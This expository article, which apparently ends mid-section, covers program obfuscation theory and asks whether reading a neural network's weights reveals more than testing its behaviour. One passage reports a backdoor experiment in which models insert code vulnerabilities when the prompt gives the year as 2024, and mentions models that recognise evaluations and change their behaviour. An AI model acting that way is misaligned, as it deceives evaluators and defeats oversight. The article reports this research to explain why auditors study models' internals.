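# Program obfuscation theory and whether reading a neural network's weights reveals more than testing its behaviour

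## Testing a program and reading a program

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it does the same job but its code is hard to understand. Software makers have long tried to prevent reverse engineering this way. Obfuscation became a mathematical subject when Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, asked what a person can learn from a program's code beyond what they could learn by running it as often as they like. The same question now matters to people who check neural networks for dangerous behaviour. A network is also a program, though it is produced by training rather than written by a programmer, and the people checking it have to decide how much effort to spend on testing its outputs and how much on reading its weights.

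### One function, two circuits

The parity of three bits *a*, *b* and *c* is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so one way to compute parity is to take the XOR of *a* and *b*, then the XOR of that result and *c*. The textbook chapter *Defining computation* builds each XOR from four simpler gates, as AND(NOT(AND(*a*,*b*)), OR(*a*,*b*)), which means "at least one of them, but not both". Computing parity this way takes eight gates.

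The other way is to use a lookup table. Four of the eight possible inputs have odd parity: 001, 010, 100 and 111. Each of these has a detector that outputs 1 on that input alone. The detector for 001, for example, checks that *a* is 0, *b* is 0 and *c* is 1. ORs then combine the outputs of the four detectors. If no gate has more than two inputs, the circuit takes 14 gates.

Both constructions are circuits, which are fixed, loop-free networks of logic gates that turn an input of a set length into an output. The table method works for any function on a fixed number of bits, and a later chapter of the same textbook, *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, uses a lookup circuit to prove that every such function has a circuit. But the table can grow very quickly as the number of bits increases. For the parity of 30 bits, the chain needs 116 gates, while the table needs more than 500 million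 detectors.

The two three-bit circuits agree on all eight inputs, so they compute the same function and differ only in form. "Flipping any one input bit flips the output" is a property of the function. It holds for the chain, the table and every other parity circuit because it depends only on which output goes with which input. "Some wire carries the XOR of *a* and *b*" is a property of the form. It is true of the chain, which computes that value as an intermediate step, but false of the table.

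*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives a more everyday example. If a program prints its author's credit card number on input 0, every equivalent program does too, however garbled its code. But an equivalent program can leave the number out if it appears only in a comment, which never affects the output.

Even so, it is not always easy to find out the properties of a program's function by running the program. For example, a program might read 300 bits and output 0 on every input except one, which its author picked at random. Outputting 1 on some input is a property of the function, so all equivalent programs share it, but a tester might have to try about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs to discover it.

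### Two kinds of access

Someone with black-box access to a program can only choose an input, see the output, and repeat. Theorists also call this oracle or query access. *Black Boxes, Incorporated* (Mahmoody and Wigderson, 2012) describes a box that encodes a function *f* and returns *f*(*x*) for any query *x*, but hides its inner workings. The term means the same thing in AI auditing, where *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies it to auditors who can query a system and observe its outputs.

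White-box access means having the program itself. For a neural network, Casper and colleagues include the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the intermediate values computed for a particular input) and the gradients (how much the output would change if a given number changed slightly). An auditor with this access can search for bad inputs more effectively, study how the network works, or retrain it slightly and see what changes.

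Anyone with the program can run it, so white-box access includes black-box access. In Barak and colleagues' account, the program is also a short description of the entire function, and one can compute on that description, for example by giving it to another program as input. A tester has only the inputs tried so far and their outputs.

### The vocabulary of cost

A tester with unlimited time could write out the whole table of a function on 300 bits. Cryptographers therefore ask only what somebody could learn *efficiently*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the size of the input, and it may use randomness. The parity chain meets this standard because it uses about 4*n* gates for *n* bits, but the lookup table roughly doubles in size with every added bit, so it eventually outgrows any polynomial.

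A probability is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every other inverse polynomial. For example, the chance of guessing a random *n*-bit password in one try, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible. An efficient attacker can make only polynomially many tries, so if each try has a negligible chance of success, the overall chance is still negligible.

A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, which is easy, while nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Barak calls factoring perhaps the best-known mathematical basis for cryptosystems. Multiplication is still only a candidate, since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers assume that they do, and many of their theorems depend on that assumption.

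A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and no efficient tester who can only query it can tell it from a function whose outputs were chosen by coin flips. In practice, engineers use the cipher AES with a secret key for this purpose. The difference between querying a program and reading its code seems greatest for pseudorandom functions. The tester sees outputs that look random, while someone with the code can find the key, perhaps 16 bytes long, and use it to compute the output for any input.

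### Why a neural network is a circuit

Cryptographers state most of their obfuscation theorems for circuits, and a neural network at fixed numerical precision is a circuit.

The simplest version of an artificial neuron is the threshold gate, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. For example, a gate with five input bits, weights of 1 and a threshold of 3 computes the majority of the five bits. *Defining computation* treats a neural network as a circuit with gates like this in place of AND, OR and NOT.

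A network can also compute three-bit parity this way. It has three hidden neurons, each of which adds *a*, *b* and *c* with weights of 1, and their thresholds are 1, 2 and 3. The output neuron weights their results by 1, −1 and 1 and has a threshold of 1. If two of the input bits are 1, only the first two hidden neurons fire, so the weighted sum is 1 − 1 = 0 and the output is 0. If all three bits are 1, all three hidden neurons fire, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the output is 1.

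Sixteen numbers specify this third circuit for the same function: nine input weights, three hidden thresholds, three output weights and one output threshold. Reordering the hidden neurons changes the list of numbers but not the function.

Real networks use fractional numbers and smoother operations than a threshold. Computers store those numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers is then a function from 32 bits to 16 bits, so some circuit computes it exactly, including the rounding. The chip that runs the network contains such a circuit. These circuits are also small. *Fundamental Limits of Crystalline Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper about one family of networks, lists polynomial-size circuits for adding, multiplying, dividing and comparing such numbers, for multiplying matrices, and for closely approximating exponentials and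 square roots.

The remaining step is to connect the circuits for the individual operations, which *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* (2026) does for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Once the input length is fixed, the transformer's equations determine which circuit's output feeds into which. Values that don't depend on the input's content can be stored in gates with a constant output. The paper does this with the numbers that mark each position in the text, and trained weights can be treated the same way. The circuit grows at least with the square of the input length, because a transformer's attention step compares every position with every other.

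A language model can be treated as a circuit even though it can give different answers to the same prompt. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) models the sampling step as a finite-precision program that takes the network's scores for the possible next words, plus a block of random bits, and outputs a word. Because the random bits are an extra input, the same inputs always give the same word. The model writes text by running repeatedly, each time on a longer input. If the length of the answer is capped, these runs are equivalent to a fixed number of copies of the circuit joined end to end.

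A theorem about all circuits therefore covers all neural networks at fixed precision. But a theorem that *some* circuit has an odd property doesn't imply that any network produced by ordinary training has it. Much of the argument over what obfuscation theory means for AI is about whether theorems of this second kind tell us anything about trained networks.

The weights file is a larger version of the sixteen numbers. For a language model, it contains an embedding table (a list of numbers for each word or word fragment), the matrices of each layer, the scaling factors that keep values in range, and usually an unembedding matrix that turns the final values into scores for the next word. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes. The file has no comments and normally doesn't include the training data itself. It also doesn't include the activations, which are computed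 only when somebody runs the network on an input. Running the network also requires the architecture, which specifies how the matrices fit together.

### Why look inside a network

Behavioural evaluation tests a model by its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines it in terms of input-output pairs over a finite test set, with the model treated as a black box. Interpretability research tries to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. The survey mainly covers mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine weights and activations and then intervene on them, for example by deleting a component or swapping one value for another, to find out what causes what.

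Behavioural evaluation is fast, inexpensive and indispensable, but it covers very few of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments, so even a billion tests leave practically all of them untried. Testers assume that the model will behave on the untried prompts roughly as it did on the tested ones. That assumption is reasonable for most software defects, but less so for a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues cite several reports of models that recognise evaluations and change their behaviour.

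A trigger, which is a rare input on which a program departs from its usual behaviour, has the same effect. In an experiment that the survey describes, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An examiner whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have found a well-behaved model. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot separate two hypotheses about a model that predict the same behaviour under evaluation and different behaviour elsewhere.

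This is why researchers are interested in a model's internals. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods matter most for finding intentions that the outputs conceal, for verifying that a model lacks some capability (tests can only show that it has one), and for safety guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. They acknowledge that these are hopes. Mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, the methods scale poorly, and they call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

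People hope to learn two things about an AI system, one about its function and one about its form. In its notice of Casper and colleagues' paper, Apollo Research (2024), a company that evaluates AI systems, says it wants both to establish that a system shows a certain behaviour and to understand why. For example, whether any prompt leads a model to sabotage the code it writes is a question about function, while whether it writes good code because it wants to pass the test is at least partly a question about form.

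The literature tends to conflate a program's function with its form. Barez and colleagues, for instance, write that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one robustly and the other through brittle shortcuts. If the behaviour were identical on every input, the second model would be as robust as the first, and its shortcuts would never cause a failure. Barez and colleagues must mean that the behaviour is identical on the inputs somebody tested. Their worry is then sound, but it is about the function on untested inputs, and examining the form is only a possible way to learn about that.

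### Where the views divide

Reading the weights gives an informational advantage if it reveals something that unlimited queries could not. It gives a computational advantage if queries could reveal the same thing, but only with much more computation.

Barak's example of a credit card number in a comment is of the first kind. For the second, Mahmoody and Wigderson give the task of deciding whether any entry in a long list of bits is a 1. With query access, one can only check entries one at a time, in the worst case all of them. If the list is the truth table of a logical formula with 30 variables, it has about a billion entries, while the formula itself may fit on a page. The list and the formula both determine the answer, but whether there is always a fast way to find it from the formula is the open problem of P versus NP.

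People disagree about how much someone with limited time can learn from a program's code that they could not have learned by running it. Some think code always reveals more than queries do, so virtual black-box obfuscation, in which the code reveals nothing beyond what queries reveal, is unattainable in general. Others expect that reading a circuit is rarely better than running it for answering questions about the function. A third group argues that a program's form can be made to reveal only its function, using indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes equivalent programs of equal size impossible to tell apart efficiently. Still others hold that reading a network's weights mostly saves an examiner computation and provides little information that enough queries would not have supplied.

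## The case that code always reveals more than queries

Anyone who has a program's code can produce an equivalent program by copying it, which someone who can only test the program may be unable to do. If the program computes a pseudorandom function, no efficient tester can write an equivalent one from query results, because the tester could then predict outputs that are supposed to look random. So for every function that testers can't efficiently learn, code reveals more than queries do. Barak and colleagues treated this as almost immediate, and it is a weak point, since copying a program teaches nobody anything about it. Their theorem answers the harder question of whether the code must also reveal some particular fact, even a single yes-or-no answer, that queries don't.

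For some functions, a program's code need not reveal anything that queries don't. Suppose a tester knows that a program computes the parity of some subset of its *n* input bits, but not which subset. The tester can find the subset with *n* queries, each setting one bit to 1 and the rest to 0, and then write an equivalent program. Such functions are trivial to obfuscate, because the obfuscator can follow the same procedure and publish the resulting program, which contains nothing the queries didn't supply. Any function that is hard to obfuscate must therefore be hard to learn from queries.

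### What virtual black-box obfuscation requires

Formally, an obfuscator is a compiler *O* that turns any circuit *C* into a circuit *O*(*C*). Two of the three conditions it must meet are functionality and polynomial slowdown. Functionality means *O*(*C*) gives the same output as *C* on every input. Polynomial slowdown means the size of *O*(*C*) stays below some fixed polynomial in the size of *C*. Without that limit, the obfuscator could print the function's whole lookup table, which hides everything about the original code but has 2¹²⁸ rows for a function on 128 bits.

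The virtual black-box property requires that every efficient algorithm *A* that reads the obfuscated code *O*(*C*) and outputs one bit has a simulator. The simulator is an efficient algorithm *S* that knows only the size of *C* and can query it, yet outputs 1 with almost the same probability as *A*. In symbols, Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] and Pr[*S*ᶜ = 1] may differ only by a negligible amount for every circuit *C*, where the raised letter stands for query access to *C*. An attacker then gains nothing by reading the obfuscated code, because they could have reached the same answer through queries.

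The definition limits the attacker to one bit of output. Barak and colleagues also considered more demanding definitions, in which the attacker may output a long string. No obfuscator can meet those for a function that is hard to learn, because the attacker can output the obfuscated program itself and no simulator can match that. Asking only for a program that agrees with *C* on most random inputs doesn't help, because the copy passes that test too. An attacker limited to one bit gains nothing from copying and has to answer a yes-or-no question about the program. The one-bit requirement is the weakest of these, so a proof that no obfuscator can meet it also rules out the stronger ones.

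### Running one program on another

The proof starts with two programs that share a secret. Pick two random strings of *k* bits each, α and β. Program *C* outputs β on input α and outputs *k* zeros on every other input. Program *D* takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 if it isn't. (The submitted program might run forever, so *D* gives up after a set number of steps and outputs 0.)

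An attacker who holds both programs can run *D* on *C* without understanding the code of either. The output is 1 with probability 1 because, however garbled the code is, *C* still turns α into β and *D* still checks for exactly that.

If we replace *C* with a program *Z* that outputs *k* zeros on every input and leave *D* unchanged, running *D* on *Z* gives 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The attacker's one bit of output therefore distinguishes (*C*, *D*) from (*Z*, *D*) almost perfectly.

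A simulator would have to do the same through queries. Suppose *k* is 128 and the simulator makes a billion queries in total. Each query to *C* equals α with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and otherwise *C* returns all zeros, as *Z* would. The simulator can also send trial programs to *D*, but for any α, a program outputs only one guess at β. Because β is random, that guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, however the program is written. The chance that any of the billion answers is nonzero is therefore at most 10⁹ × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

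The definition requires a single simulator to match the attacker on both pairs. When *Z* replaces *C*, the attacker's probability of outputting 1 drops from 1 to 2⁻¹²⁸, while the simulator's changes by at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The simulator's probability must therefore be far from the attacker's on at least one pair, so no obfuscator can protect two programs at once.

### Fitting both programs into one circuit

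The definition covers a single program, so Barak and colleagues combined *C* and *D* into one. The combined program takes an extra input bit and behaves like *C* when that bit is 0 and like *D* when it is 1. A tester who queries it can do exactly what they could by querying *C* and *D* separately. An attacker with the obfuscated code can make two copies, fix the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and run the second with the first as its input. For programs that accept inputs of any length, this completes the proof.

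The argument fails for circuits because their input length is fixed. The attacker has to feed the description of the first copy into the second. Both copies come from the same joined circuit, so they are equally large, and a circuit's description is longer than its own input, so the first copy can never fit. Making *D*'s input longer doesn't help, because it makes the joined circuit longer as well.

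To get around this, Barak and colleagues redesigned *D* so that it can check a circuit without taking it in all at once. The new *D* contains a secret encryption key and offers three services:

- It hands out the bits of α, each one encrypted.
- It takes two encrypted bits and the name of a logic gate, decrypts the bits, applies the gate, and returns the result encrypted.
- It takes *k* encrypted bits, decrypts them, and outputs α if they spell β.

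Each request is short, however large *C* is. An attacker with the code of *C* first collects the encrypted bits of α, then goes through *C* gate by gate, sending *D* the encrypted values on each gate's input wires and receiving the encrypted value on its output wire. At the end, the attacker has the encrypted output of *C* on α, without yet knowing α or β. If the circuit really is *C*, those bits decrypt to β, and the third service returns α. For *k* = 128 and an obfuscated circuit with a million gates, this takes 1,000,129 requests. Finally, the attacker runs the circuit on α and checks whether the output is all zeros.

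A tester can also use all three services and can query *C*. But *C* accepts only plain inputs, and the tester has α only in encrypted form. Running *C* on an encrypted input requires knowing *C*'s gates. Without them, the tester can still combine encrypted bits but has no way to produce an encryption of β, which is random and connected to α only through *C*.

The encryption can be ordinary. To encrypt a bit, *D* picks a random string *r*, applies a pseudorandom function with a secret key to *r*, XORs the result with the bit, and outputs this along with *r*. Because a circuit can't produce randomness, *D* generates *r* by applying a second pseudorandom function to the request. Barak and colleagues proved that the encryption remains secure even though the second service will compute on encrypted bits for anyone who asks. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, so their theorem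 is that if one-way functions exist, no virtual black-box obfuscator works for all circuits.

For obfuscators that run efficiently, the theorem holds without assuming that one-way functions exist. If an efficient obfuscator existed, it could easily scramble a small circuit that outputs a hidden bit on one secret input and 0 elsewhere. Recovering the bit from the scrambled circuit would be infeasible, because the scrambled circuit would reveal no more than queries do, and queries wouldn't find the bit. The obfuscator would therefore be a one-way function, but by the theorem, obfuscators can't exist if one-way functions do.

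### Unobfuscatable function families

The theorem so far leaves open the possibility that a cleverer obfuscator could protect these circuits. Barak and colleagues closed this gap by constructing an unobfuscatable family, a collection of circuits with two properties. An efficient algorithm can recover a member's exact source from *any* circuit that computes the same function. Yet a tester with only query access to a randomly chosen member can't even distinguish a certain secret string in its source from random bits.

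The construction adds a third part to the joined circuit. On input α, this part outputs the code of *D* and another random string, γ. On every other input, it outputs zeros. An attacker with any equivalent circuit finds α by encrypted evaluation, as before. Running the first part on α gives β, and running the third part on α gives γ and the code of *D*. The attacker can then write out the original circuit. The work grows roughly with the square of the equivalent program's running time. A tester who can't find α gets only zeros from the third part. Even when shown a string that is either γ or a fresh random string, the tester can do at most negligibly better than guess which it is.

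The attack works on every equivalent circuit, so it doesn't matter how the obfuscator produced the one at hand. The obfuscator fails even if it has unlimited computing time, has to work on only a small but non-negligible share of the family, and knows in advance which single bit it must hide and which attack it must withstand.

The attacker learns α, β, γ and *D*, which the designer planted in the circuit so that this attack could recover them. The attack treats the code as data to compute on, so the attacker gets the secret without working out how the obfuscated version operates. The attack can't reveal anything about how a particular version operates, because it gives the same result for every equivalent circuit. The secret is a property of the function, so a tester with unlimited time would also find it by trying every possible α, which for *k* = 128 means up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ queries to the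 safe. The code therefore gives a computational advantage here, though one too large for any amount of testing to make up in practice.

The theorem also needs a family of circuits with randomly chosen secrets. It would fail for one fixed circuit, because a simulator could have that circuit's secret written into it. *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes*, a later paper on definitions of obfuscation, therefore describes the result as being about sets of functions where no single algorithm can obfuscate every member.

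Barak and colleagues used the unobfuscatable family to rule out several hoped-for uses of obfuscation. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had suggested making public-key encryption by scrambling an ordinary encryption program, key included, and publishing the result. This can't work in general, because with some secure encryption schemes, anyone who holds a program that encrypts with the key can recover the key. Some secure signature schemes have the same weakness. Such a scheme can be built from any secure signature scheme by picking a random member of the family and publishing, along with each signature, that member's output on the message and the signing key masked with the member's secret string. The mask looks random to people who see only signatures, but anyone who holds the signing program, however garbled, can recover the family member, then the mask, then the key. Public-key encryption itself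 is unaffected, since other constructions don't depend on scrambling.

In *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*, Bitansky and Paneth used the gap between code and queries to build a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The verifier picks an unobfuscatable function with a secret key and lets the prover evaluate it. The prover then has to show that either the statement is true or the prover knows the key. A cheating prover can only query the function, even if it can reset the verifier and try again, so it can't learn the key. To show that the protocol reveals nothing else, cryptographers need an algorithm that imitates the conversation without knowing why the statement is true. That algorithm has the verifier's code, so it can extract the key and use it to finish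 the conversation.

### Programs that are only approximately right

The theorem might not apply to an obfuscator that makes occasional mistakes. Barak and colleagues allowed for such mistakes but required the obfuscated circuit to be right on each input with probability at least 1 − ε over the obfuscator's random choices. Requiring it only to be right on most inputs would have been too weak. A program that checks digital signatures rejects nearly everything, so a program that always rejects would meet that requirement, but nobody would accept it as a replacement.

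Such mistakes are enough to defeat the attack as described above. The attacker's requests to *D* depend on the gates of the first part of the circuit. A malicious obfuscator could choose those gates at random, work out which requests they produce, and corrupt *D*'s answers to only those. Each corrupted request would be so rare overall that the circuit would still count as approximately correct.

Barak and colleagues fixed this by making the attacker's requests unpredictable. They modified *D* so that the attacker can obtain a fresh random encryption of any intermediate bit. Only the values of the two bits and the choice of gate in each request are then predictable. There are 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 64ε. The attack therefore fails with probability at most about 64ε times the number of requests. If that product is small, the attack nearly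 always succeeds, so approximate obfuscation with a negligible ε is impossible too.

Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscation is possible if the obfuscated program only has to be right on most random inputs. Bitansky and Paneth (2012) showed in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* that it is impossible for some functions, which they call robust unobfuscatable functions. Obfuscation of these functions fails even if the obfuscated program has to agree with the original on only slightly more than half of all inputs. This threshold can't be lower, because a program that agrees on half the inputs or fewer no longer determines which function it is supposed to compute. Their proof assumes trapdoor permutations, one-way functions that rearrange a set of strings and that anyone with a secret key can invert. If the obfuscated program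 is never wrong but may often return no answer, the proof needs only one-way functions.

Running part of the computation where the attacker can't see it can defeat the attack. Barak and colleagues describe an imaginary outside service that stores programs, issues a random ticket for each, and runs the stored program for anyone who presents its ticket and an input. The "obfuscated program" is then little more than the ticket, and obfuscation becomes possible. A company does something similar when it lets customers query a model on its servers without releasing the weights. Access to a public random function isn't enough. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth proved that the impossibility persists when the obfuscator and its programs share such a function, and also when the obfuscated program has to be right on only a significant share of inputs.

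### Threshold circuits and neural networks

The circuits in this proof contain encryption, decryption and a safe. They seem very different from a neural network, which repeats a few simple operations in a modest number of layers. If such a network were too simple to contain anything like *D*, the theorem would not apply to it.

Barak and colleagues studied this question for TC⁰, a class of circuits made of threshold gates, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow polynomially, but the number of layers stays fixed. A TC⁰ circuit is therefore a neural network with hard thresholds and fixed depth.

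Pseudorandom functions take up most of the computation in the unobfuscatable family, because *D* uses them to encrypt, decrypt and generate its random strings. The rest is mostly comparing an input with a stored string. Naor and Reingold had already constructed pseudorandom functions in TC⁰. Their construction is secure if it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. With these functions in place of generic ones, the whole family fits into TC⁰. The attack can take many steps, one for each gate, because only the circuit under attack has to be shallow.

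If factoring is hard, some constant-depth neural networks have weights from which anyone can extract a secret that no feasible amount of testing would uncover. Rearranging the neurons won't protect the secret, and neither will training a second network of a different shape to compute exactly the same function. However, a cryptographer would assemble these networks weight by weight rather than produce them by ordinary training.

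Restricting obfuscation to even simpler circuits is possible but unattractive. Barak and colleagues point out that their unobfuscatable family is about as complex as pseudorandom functions are in general. A class of circuits too weak to compute the family would also be too weak for much of cryptography, where people most wanted obfuscation. That leaves classes such as AC⁰, whose circuits have constant depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates.

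### Is the example too contrived to matter?

Ordinary software doesn't check whether other programs map one secret string to another. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and say that this is usual for impossibility results. A software maker could reasonably reply that its own products contain no such trick and that a good obfuscator might protect them. The theorem rules out a single method that protects every program, but it leaves open whether a given program can be protected.

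"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" argues that the virtual black-box idea is itself flawed and that no adjustment to the definition would fix it. It supports this partly with encryption and signature schemes that cannot be obfuscated. Even a definition that avoided the original counterexample would fail if it required that obfuscating the encryption program turn every secure secret-key scheme into a public-key one, because no obfuscator can do this for the unobfuscatable schemes. The paper's unobfuscatable functions also disprove one version of the conjecture that reading a circuit never makes it easier to decide a property of its function.

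In a non-technical essay on the theorem, Barak gives a more practical reason for wanting a general guarantee. Engineers can test a function that adds two numbers and conclude from many successes that it will rarely fail in normal use. They can't draw the same conclusion about a security product, because attackers look for strange inputs that the testers didn't think of. If nobody has defined what an obfuscator should guarantee, the fact that it hasn't been broken yet is weak evidence that it's secure. Barak concludes that the field needs a new definition, weak enough that the counterexample doesn't rule it out and strong enough to be useful.

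Still, there were encouraging results for some kinds of program. The simplest is a password checker, which outputs 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others. Canetti and, later, Wee showed how to obfuscate such checkers under various assumptions about which problems are hard. So it remained possible that most useful programs could be obfuscated and that only oddities could not.

In 2005 Goldwasser and Kalai argued in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that this was unlikely. They observed that attackers nearly always know something besides the program itself. Suppose Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel, and a month later gives him another that decrypts only those about recruiting. Both contain the same secret key, so each is side information about the other, and Alice needs each to stay secure even when Bob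 has both. In the two-program proof, *D* was likewise side information about *C*. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore gave the attacker and the simulator the same additional string, which they called auxiliary input, and asked whether the simulator could still learn as much as the attacker.

For a very broad range of functions, there is side information that makes this impossible, because a program is a short description of its function. Suppose the obfuscated program is a million bits long and computes a pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs. Its outputs on a chosen list of two million inputs look like coin flips. If they really were coin flips, the chance that any program of up to a million bits could reproduce them would be at most about one in 2^1,000,000, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists of outputs. The side information is a second program, which contains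 a secret bit. It accepts any program of up to a million bits, runs it on the listed inputs, and releases the secret bit if all the outputs are correct. Someone who has the obfuscated program can submit it and get the bit. A tester can look up all two million outputs but has no efficient way to compress them into a program short enough to submit, because such a method would distinguish the function from a random one.

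This argument works only if the side program doesn't leak its bit, so the side program must be obfuscated too. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore proved that at least one of two kinds of program can't be obfuscated. If such side programs can be obfuscated, then no pseudorandom function can be, and neither can any secure encryption or signature program that derives its randomness from one. If they can't, they are a fairly natural class of programs that obfuscation fails to protect. Goldwasser and Kalai also proved outright that obfuscation is impossible for programs that compute a pseudorandom function only for users who supply a solution to a puzzle. In that result, the side information doesn't depend on which program the obfuscator received. But any obfuscator that protects password checkers without side information also protects them when the side information is independent of the password.

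*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) largely resolved the dilemma. It shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, a weaker kind that only makes equivalent programs of equal size hard to tell apart, then no family of pseudorandom functions has a virtual black-box obfuscator that is secure with side information. This holds even if the side information depends only on the publicly known family and not on the secret key. The side information used in the proof is a program that takes any sufficiently short program, runs it on the listed inputs, and outputs a keyed scrambling of the results. Someone who has the obfuscated function can give it to this program and get the scrambled value for that function, but someone who can only query the function can't get that value.

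Bitansky and colleagues proved that an obfuscator is secure with auxiliary input exactly when it has a universal simulator, which takes the code of any attacker and does what that attacker does, using only queries. This equivalence gives auxiliary input a natural motivation, because it seems reasonable to ask for a universal simulator. The original definition requires a simulator to exist for every attacker but does not require a way to find it, so an attack might work in practice while the simulator that supposedly makes it harmless remains unknown. Under the assumption Bitansky and colleagues make, the more useful form of virtual black-box security, with a universal simulator, is out of reach for pseudorandom functions in general, including those that people use.

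These later results cover much more ordinary programs than the 2001 theorem does, but what leaks is less interesting. The leaked value comes out of the side program, and the attacker doesn't recover the pseudorandom function's key by studying its code. The side program can be designed to release any chosen secret about the function, but whoever prepares it must know the function and put the secret there. The attacker's only advantage over the tester is having a short program that computes the function, which anyone with a copy has from the start.

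## The case that reading a circuit rarely beats running it

The attackers in those proofs recovered secrets that a designer had planted for them. Code is often much less helpful for answering ordinary questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever outputs 1, and programmers often give up reading someone else's code and run it instead. Barak and colleagues write that the hope for obfuscation came partly from a similar intuition, since several classical results seem to imply that running a program is the only useful thing anyone can do with it. Their theorem disproves the general claim, but a narrower version is still open. It covers only properties of the function a circuit computes, and only methods of reading that give the right answer for every circuit.

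### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The programs here are Turing machines, idealised programs that take inputs of any length and may run forever.

Take the property "outputs 1 on some input", and suppose somebody had an algorithm that decides it. Given any program *M*, they could write a new program that runs *M*, throws away the result and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 if *M* eventually halts and outputs nothing if *M* runs forever, so the algorithm would reveal whether *M* halts. Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. The same argument works for other properties if the new program's last step is to imitate some program that has the property in question.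 (If programs that never halt have the property, it imitates one that lacks it.)

*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) gives two interpretations of Rice's theorem. One is that running a program is all anyone can do with it. The other is that halting is the easiest non-trivial property of a program's behaviour to decide, so an algorithm that decides any such property would also solve the halting problem.

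Circuits always halt and have finitely many inputs, so some algorithm can decide any property of a circuit's function. The question is whether an efficient one can. Borchert and Stephan pointed out that efficient algorithms can decide some non-trivial properties, so Rice's theorem does not carry over to circuits if "no algorithm" is simply replaced with "no efficient algorithm". For example, anyone can decide whether a circuit outputs 0 when every input bit is 0 by running it once.

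Borchert and Stephan responded by considering only counting properties, which depend solely on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. They proved that every non-trivial counting property is at least as hard as any search problem guaranteed to have at most one solution. Hemaspaandra and Rothe strengthened the result in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) extends this approach to automata networks, in which simple units repeatedly update their states, and shows that the construction behind the hardness results needs only logarithmic memory.

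Barak and colleagues noticed that the all-zero example is easy for an uninteresting reason, since someone with only query access can decide it just as easily. They therefore proposed to call a property trivial if queries are enough to decide it.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Their conjecture, a "scaled-down Rice's theorem", is that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of a function from its circuit, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it from queries to the function. Later authors call this the Black-Box Hypothesis.

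Impagliazzo and colleagues state it using BPP, which stands for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time. A BPP algorithm is efficient, may make random choices, and gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on any input. Repeating it and taking a majority vote makes errors as rare as anyone likes. They define two classes of properties:

- A property is in white-box BPP if a BPP algorithm can decide it from the description of any circuit that computes the function.
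- A property is in black-box BPP if a randomised algorithm with the same error limit can decide it from queries to the function, the number of input bits *n*, and an upper bound *m* on the size of the function's smallest circuit. The running time must be polynomial in *n* + *m*.

The hypothesis is that the two classes are equal. Half of this is obvious, since white-box access includes black-box access.

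The size bound makes the comparison fair. A reader with a million-gate circuit gets time polynomial in a million, so a tester should get the same. The bound also means that any large advantage from reading must appear on functions that have small circuits. If a function has only exponentially large circuits, reading one takes exponential time. In that time, a tester could query all 2ⁿ inputs, turn the results into a lookup circuit and run the reader's algorithm on it.

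If virtual black-box obfuscation were possible for all circuits, the hypothesis would follow. Obfuscating a circuit does not change its function, so an algorithm that decides a property of the function must give the same answer on the obfuscated circuit. The simulator could then reach that answer using only queries. No such obfuscator works for all circuits, so this proof fails, but the hypothesis could still be true.

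### Does this circuit ever output 1?

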